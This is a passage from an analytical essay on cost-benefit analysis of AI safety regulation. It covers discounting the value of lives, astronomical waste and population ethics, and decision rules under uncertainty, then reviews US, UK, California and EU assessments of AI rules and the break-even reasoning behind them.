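Lives need different treatment from dollars because the dollar value of a life rises with income. After ten years of 10 percent growth, people would be 2.6 times as rich, and with γ at 2, Jones's formula would put the dollar value of a year of life 7.4 times as high. This increase roughly cancels the heavier discounting. An analyst who discounted future deaths at 21 percent but kept the value of a life at $10 million would therefore give those deaths far too little weight. Pure time preference still applies to lives, and in Jones's models lowering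 it makes the planner less willing to accept risk for growth alone but much more willing if AI also lengthens lives.

### People who may never exist

Advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concludes that someone who wants the greatest total welfare should care most about safety, meaning the probability that humanity eventually reaches that future. He gives speed less weight, although some of these lives never happen if people develop the technology later.

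Suppose the future could last a billion years, each equally good. A year's delay loses one-billionth of its value, while cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves one-thousandth. That cut would justify a delay of up to a million years. If only people now alive count, and superintelligence would end all deaths, the same cut would justify a delay of about seven weeks. Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends much shorter waits because it takes this second, person-affecting view.

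The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that Bostrom originally used the phrase for the loss from delay, but writers often use it for the loss from extinction. In the example of a future lasting a billion years, extinction loses a billion times as much as a one-year delay.

The impersonal argument works only if the discount rate is very close to zero. At 1 percent a year, an endless future of equally good years is worth only about as much as 100 such years today. A year's delay then loses 1 percent of that value, so the cut in risk justifies waiting only about five weeks.

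Defenders of the person-affecting view can also reply that a person who never exists misses nothing. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills people and destroys what they care about, but the absence of later generations harms nobody. This fits the common belief that people have no duty to have as many happy children as possible.

A policy that ruined the climate over two centuries would also change who met whom, and therefore which children were born. The people living in the ruined world would not have existed without the policy, so if their lives were still worth living, the strict version implies that it harmed none of them. Yet the policy seems clearly wrong. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

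Adding up everyone's welfare also leads to a problem. Ten billion people with a utility of 6 each have a total of 60 billion. A trillion people with a utility of 0.1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 100 billion, so the second population counts as better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

Growiec and Prettner allow for moral views between caring about total welfare and caring about average welfare. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year and population grows by 0.5 percent a year, the discount rate is about 0.5 percent for someone who cares about total welfare and 1 percent for someone who cares about average welfare. The choice of moral view can therefore change the discount rate as much as a dispute about the evidence can.

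### When tiny probabilities decide everything

Counting an enormous future also gives great weight to very unlikely events. Suppose 10¹⁸ people could live in the future. A project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of making their lives possible would save an expected million lives, as many as a project certain to rescue a million people today. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" to accept this kind of trade however small the probability.

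Claims about tiny chances of extreme loss are easy to invent and can support opposite policies. One person might claim a one-in-a-trillion chance that a pause saves humanity, another an equal chance that it causes permanent stagnation, and nobody could show who was right. Jones's formula has the same problem when γ is 1 or less, even if it doesn't count people not yet born.

One solution is to limit how much value any outcome can have, much as Weitzman limits the loss from death. But once the total is close to the limit, saving another billion people adds almost nothing to it. Another solution is to ignore very small probabilities. But officials who ignored every risk below one in a million would ignore 10,000 separate dangers of one in two million each, even though together these carry a risk of about 0.5 percent.

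This worry is a weak objection to large AI safety policies, because their supporters usually claim to change the risk by far more than one part in a trillion. The invented safety rule would cover its cost over ten years if it cut the risk by one part in 2,000, counting only Americans now alive. The objection is much stronger against a small research grant whose supporters can justify it only by multiplying a tiny effect by trillions of future lives.

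### Four ways to choose a policy

People who distrust expected value can use other decision rules. The table gives an invented example in which outcomes are scored from 0, for extinction, to 100, for AI arriving at full speed without a catastrophe. In the example, experts disagree about whether the risk is low or high, and the analyst gives the high estimate a 10 percent chance of being right.

| Policy | Value if no catastrophe | Risk (low / high estimate) | Value if low estimate is right | Value if high estimate is right | Expected value | Largest regret |
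|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | 1% / 40% | 99.0 | 60.0 | 95.1 | 19.8 |
| Safety rule | 94 | 0.5% / 20% | 93.5 | 75.2 | 91.7 | 5.5 |
| Long pause | 84 | 0.1% / 5% | 83.9 | 79.8 | 83.5 | 15.1 |
| Never build | 70 | 0% / 0% | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 29.0 |

An analyst who maximizes expected value chooses full speed, but would switch to the safety rule if the high estimate had at least a 27 percent chance of being right, and to the long pause if that chance were above 68 percent. Expected value does not account for how poorly anyone knows these chances, so a guess of 10 percent counts as much as a 10 percent chance measured in thousands of trials.

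A risk ceiling, such as the one in Gan's scenario, rules out any policy whose risk exceeds it. The average risks here are 4.9 percent for full speed, 2.5 percent for the safety rule, 0.6 percent for the long pause and 0 percent for never building AI. If officials choose the most valuable policy below the ceiling, a ceiling of 5 percent leads to full speed, 3 percent to the safety rule, 1 percent to the long pause and 0.5 percent to never building AI. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose a related approach for AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, in which people look for a good enough result within social and environmental limits instead of the best possible one.

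A ceiling on risk ignores what people gain by taking the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses limits for physics experiments of far less than one chance in 10¹⁵ a year, and accepts that they might be too strict according to some cost-benefit analyses. A ceiling also allows a policy whose risk is just below it, even if a slightly more expensive policy would be much safer.

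Regret is how much less value the chosen policy gives than the best policy would have given, under whichever estimate proves right. If the high estimate is right, full speed gives 60 when a long pause would have given 79.8, a regret of 19.8. The safety rule's regret is never more than 5.5, so someone who wants to minimize the largest possible regret would choose it. They would make the same choice even if the high estimate had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, because this method doesn't use probabilities.

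An official who considers only the worst plausible estimate chooses the long pause, which gives 79.8 if the risk is high. One who weights that estimate and expected value equally chooses the safety rule. Experiments suggest that people give extra weight to deadly outcomes. Blasco and Chichilnisky (2016), in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*, describe a study that offered people $220,000 to swallow one pill from a billion identical ones, of which one was deadly. If a life is valued at $10 million, one cent would compensate for the risk. They argue that risk aversion can't explain people's answers, although some people may have found a one-in-a-billion chance hard to imagine.

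Considering only the worst estimate ignores everything else experts believe, and gives great power to whoever decides which estimates are plausible. It can also favor speed. If the worst plausible result of a long pause were a war that reduced the pause's value to 50, the same official would choose the safety rule instead.

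## How governments assess AI rules in practice

Most officials follow written guidance rather than choosing their own decision rule. The guidance sets out which effects an assessment must cover, how to discount them, and how to treat benefits that have no price. Agencies following it have estimated in some detail the cost of the paperwork that AI rules create, but none of the assessments described here gives a probability for a catastrophe.

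### Circular A-4

US federal agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance on regulatory analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews major rules. The version in force, dated September 2003, has agencies discount future effects at both 3 and 7 percent. American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* explains that the 3 percent rate reflects how society trades consumption now against consumption later, while the 7 percent rate reflects the average pre-tax return on private capital.

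OMB replaced the 2003 Circular A-4 in November 2023. The new version set a default discount rate of 2 percent, let agencies give extra weight to gains and losses for poorer people, and recommended a global point of view. It applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, 2023). Agencies had about eleven months to use it before President Trump signed Executive Order 14192 on January 31, 2025. The order directs OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025).

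The same order limits the cost of new rules. An agency proposing a new rule has to name at least ten existing rules to repeal, and from fiscal year 2026 OMB gives each agency an allowance for added costs. Benefits do not increase the allowance, so a rule that saved thousands of lives would use up as much of it as an equally costly rule that saved none. The order exempts rules related to national security, and this exemption might cover some rules on frontier AI.

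Agencies have also been told to repeal or cut back existing rules based on whether a statute requires them, regardless of their costs and benefits. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, call this a major departure from the respect for economic analysis that began under President Reagan, who in 1981 told agencies to regulate only if the benefits outweighed the costs.

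In March 2026, OMB published new discount rates for Circular A-94, but they do not apply to regulatory analysis (OMB, 2026). The rates for an AI rule are therefore still 3 and 7 percent. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, argues that research since 2003 justifies updating Circular A-4, though with some caveats. Robinson is more concerned that agencies struggle to carry out good analysis under either version of the circular.

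Under the 2003 circular, an agency that can't quantify a benefit should describe it and explain why no number is possible. If the benefit matters to the decision, the agency should also do a break-even analysis, working out how large the benefit would have to be for the rule to cover its costs.

### The Green Book

The British Treasury's equivalent is the Green Book. Its 2022 edition uses a discount rate of 3.5 percent for the first 30 years, 3 percent up to year 75 and 2.5 percent for the next 50 years. Effects on health and life have a lower schedule, which starts at 1.5 percent. The table shows how the official rates discount financial damage, holding each US rate constant.

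| Guidance | Rate | Value today of $1 trillion of damage in 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular A-4, 2003 (higher rate) | 7% | $131 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Circular A-4, 2003 (lower rate) | 3% | $412 billion | $52 billion |
| Circular A-4, 2023 | 2% | $552 billion | $138 billion |
| Green Book, 2022 | 3.5%, then falling | $356 billion | $51 billion |

The British discount rate is made up of two percentage points for expected growth, half a point for pure time preference and, unusually, one point for catastrophes and other upheavals that could wipe out a policy's returns. In the Green Book, catastrophe is therefore a reason to give the future less weight, not a harm that a policy might prevent. This is sensible for an ordinary road scheme, but it treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed even when the policy is a rule meant to reduce that risk.

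The Green Book's version of break-even analysis is the switching value, the value an uncertain input would need to take to change the recommendation.

### California's automated-decision rules

California has produced one of the most detailed economic assessments of AI rules. The rules cover software that makes important decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Businesses have to notify people, explain the decision on request and in many cases let them opt out. The rules received final approval on September 23, 2025, in a package with rules on cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments, according to White & Case's *CPPA finalizes rules on ADMT, risk assessments, and cybersecurity audits requirements*.

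In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated for the state's privacy agency what the original proposal would cost. They assumed that a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law would have to comply with the automated-decision rules. Each would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. Averaging the scenarios gives $835 million in the first year. The economists based the hours on their own understanding of the rules and on what industry experts told them about other parts of the package.

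The assessment describes the benefits of the automated-decision rules over several pages but does not quantify them. It lists less discrimination in hiring and lending, more control over personal data, and better health from reduced stress. The only benefit it values in dollars is a reduction in cybercrime, which comes from the audits and risk assessments.

Behnke and colleagues estimated that the rules would bring a benefit of $66 billion in 2036. They started with the losses that Californians report to the FBI from seven types of cybercrime, and projected that these would rise from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105 billion in 2036. They multiplied these losses by five because victims of one kind of ransomware had reported only about a fifth of attacks. They then assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of the losses, a figure from an IBM survey in which companies with poor legal compliance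 had costlier data breaches.

The projection deserves little trust. It implies actual losses of $526 billion in 2036, more than a tenth of everything California now produces in a year. Reported losses for the whole United States totaled $37 billion from 2019 to 2023. Part of the problem is how Behnke and colleagues calculated growth rates. They divided each crime's total growth by the number of years and must then have compounded the result, since losses could not otherwise rise 44-fold in nine years. If losses grow eightfold in seven years, for example, this method gives a rate of 100 percent a year, but the compound rate is 35 percent. Seven more years at 100 percent would multiply losses by 128 instead of eight.

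The agency later narrowed the rules and phased in the audits. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives the revised figures.

| | Original proposal | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses under the automated-decision rules | 13,082 to 52,326 | 5,233 |
| Cost of the whole package over ten years | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Quantified benefits over ten years | $186 billion | $282 billion |
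| Quantified benefits in the tenth year | $66 billion | $111 billion |
| Quantified benefits of the automated-decision rules | None | None |

The estimated benefits of the rules rose by half even though the rules became weaker and slower. The main reason appears to be that the ten-year window moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, swapping a year of modest projected crime for one with far more.

This assessment does include growth, using a model of the state's economy. The model estimated that the original package's first-year cost of $3.5 billion would reduce state GDP by $27 billion and employment by 98,000 jobs, mostly because businesses would invest less. For the final version, it estimated that state GDP would be $375 billion higher by the tenth year, again because of the cybercrime projection. The assessment does not estimate deaths or consider an AI catastrophe.

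Business groups also criticized the assessment, but for understating costs. In a critique hosted by the California Chamber of Commerce, CMC (2024) objected that the direct costs cover only wages and payments to contractors, and omit the effects of changes in consumer and business behavior. For example, if many customers opted out of automated decisions, a lender might have to hire staff to review applications by hand.

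### The European AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act focused on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For a typical system costing €170,000, the Commission expected the developer to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Organizations using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The assessment described the effects on safety and fundamental rights, the main reasons for the law, but did not quantify them. On growth, it argued that people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it.

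The Act comes closest to addressing catastrophe in its rules on "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added these rules during negotiations, after the Commission had finished its assessment, so the 2021 figures do not cover them.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and postpone the high-risk rules by up to 16 months. It published a staff working document instead of a full impact assessment. The Commission expected its wider package of digital reforms to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. This figure covers the same kind of compliance cost as in 2021, now counted as a saving, and excludes the value of any harm that the postponed rules would have prevented.

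### Frontier AI laws

California's SB 53, which covers the companies building the largest models, comes much closer to the subject of Jones's models. But the state's requirement for a full economic assessment applies to agency regulations with an impact above $50 million, not to laws the legislature writes, such as SB 53. For such bills, legislative committees estimate the effect on the state's own budget. SB 53 requires the state to process incident reports, enforce penalties and plan a public computing cluster. The committees' estimates cover such expenses but leave out the companies' costs and the value of safer technology.

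SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An economist could use the dollar threshold in a cost-benefit estimate. If the law cost companies $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would break even by preventing one $1 billion incident every 50 years.

Legislators have no standard method for comparing AI bills, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026). The paper's tool scores how strongly a bill emphasizes aims such as safety or industrial policy, but it does not estimate what the bill would achieve.

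### A White House account of the benefits

Governments also publish estimates of what AI will add to the economy, usually in separate documents. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, collects nine studies. Most forecast how much larger AI will make GDP after about ten years, and the estimates range from about 1 to 45 percent. That is an extra 0.1 to 3.8 percentage points of growth a year over a decade. For comparison, the report cites an estimate that the information technology revolution raised US GDP by about 14 percent.

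The highest entry, 45 percent, is an annual growth rate. It comes from a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the economy grows that fast once machines can do every human task. After ten years at that rate, the economy would be 41 times as large.

AI investment raised GDP at an annualized rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and the Council argues that this seemingly rules out the lowest few forecasts. That doesn't follow, because Acemoglu's forecast, the lowest in the table, is about what AI will add to output through higher productivity, and the Council acknowledges in a footnote that the 1.3 percent comes before any productivity gains.

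The report largely excludes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. That is reasonable for a study of current data, but it leaves out the case in which growth would be fastest and the danger greatest. Officials therefore can't use these figures to judge a rule aimed at such systems.

### Why compliance costs get numbers

Compliance costs are easier to estimate than catastrophes because wages are public and companies can say how long an audit takes. California's official form also requires agencies to state what a rule will cost businesses, but rulemaking law only encourages them to put a dollar value on benefits, according to a printed note on the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*. A company facing a $30,000 bill will dispute a low estimate, but nobody knows that they are among the people a rule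 would save from a disaster.

Better data on costs only partly explain the gap, because officials were willing to guess at costs but not at benefits. The $835 million estimate for automated decisions rests on guesses about how many businesses would have to comply and how long the work would take. After the agency narrowed the rules, it estimated their cost over ten years at $448 million, about half of the earlier estimate for the first year alone.

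Break-even analysis offers a way around this. California has 39 million residents, so a cost of $448 million over ten years comes to about $1.14 per person a year. The automated-decision rules are worthwhile if the average Californian would pay that much for the notices, explanations and chances to opt out. Or, if an unfair rejection for a job or loan costs someone $10,000, the rules need to prevent about 4,500 a year. Readers can judge whether either condition is likely to be met, which is hard to do with benefits that have no dollar value attached.

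### What a $10 billion rule has to achieve

The same method works for a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans. At $10 million a life, the loss would be $3,400 trillion. A $10 billion federal AI safety rule would therefore be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of the catastrophe by about 3 in a million, which is the cost of the rule divided by the loss.

Choices in the official guidance do not change this figure much. If the catastrophe were 20 years away, discounting would raise the required cut to about 5 in a million at a 3 percent rate and 11 in a million at 7 percent. The true increase would be smaller, since the dollar value of a life grows with income. Counting everyone in the world, as the 2023 circular's global viewpoint would suggest, lowers the figure to about 0.7 in a million when the value of a life is proportional to income.

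The result shows that $10 billion is small compared with the possible loss, but it is not evidence that the rule works. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent would only have to believe that the rule removes one part in 3,400 of it. Almost any rule presented as a safety measure, even a badly written one, could meet that standard, because nobody can show that an effect so small is absent.

A $10 billion subsidy for faster AI development would pass the same test if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe by 3 in a million, perhaps by improving defenses against pandemics. Supporters of a safety rule have to show that it makes a catastrophe less likely before the size of the benefit matters.

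Governments can estimate how much a rule lowers risk by breaking its effect into steps. Suppose a rule requires companies to test new models for dangerous abilities before release. A supporter might put the total risk of disaster at 1 percent and estimate that 60 percent of it comes from companies the rule covers, that the tests would catch 20 percent of dangerous models, and that a failed test would prevent the disaster 30 percent of the time. The rule then lowers the risk by 360 in a million. A skeptic might put the total risk at 0.1 percent and the three steps at 30, 5 and 10 percent, which gives 1.5 in a million, half the reduction the rule needs. These numbers are invented, but researchers could improve some of them, for example by building models with known dangerous abilities and measuring how many the tests detect.

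The $10 billion also has to include the benefits that the rule delays. In Anthropic's substantial scenario, delaying all of AI's economic effects by a year would reduce output in 2030 by $1.2 trillion. If AI also cut US death rates by 1 percent, it would save 34,000 lives a year at Jones's baseline. The table adds the lost output and lives to the rule's compliance cost, assuming that both losses are proportional to the length of the delay.

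| Delay the rule causes | Compliance cost | Lost output | Value of lives lost | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $0 | $0 | 3 in a million |
| One month | $10 billion | $100 billion | $28 billion | 41 in a million |
| One year | $10 billion | $1,200 billion | $340 billion | 456 in a million |

If a rule delays AI by a year, compliance makes up less than 1 percent of the total cost, although official assessments measure it most carefully. The supporter's testing rule, which lowers the risk by 360 in a million, easily passes if it delays AI by a month but fails if the delay is a year. The skeptic would reject the rule even if it caused no delay.
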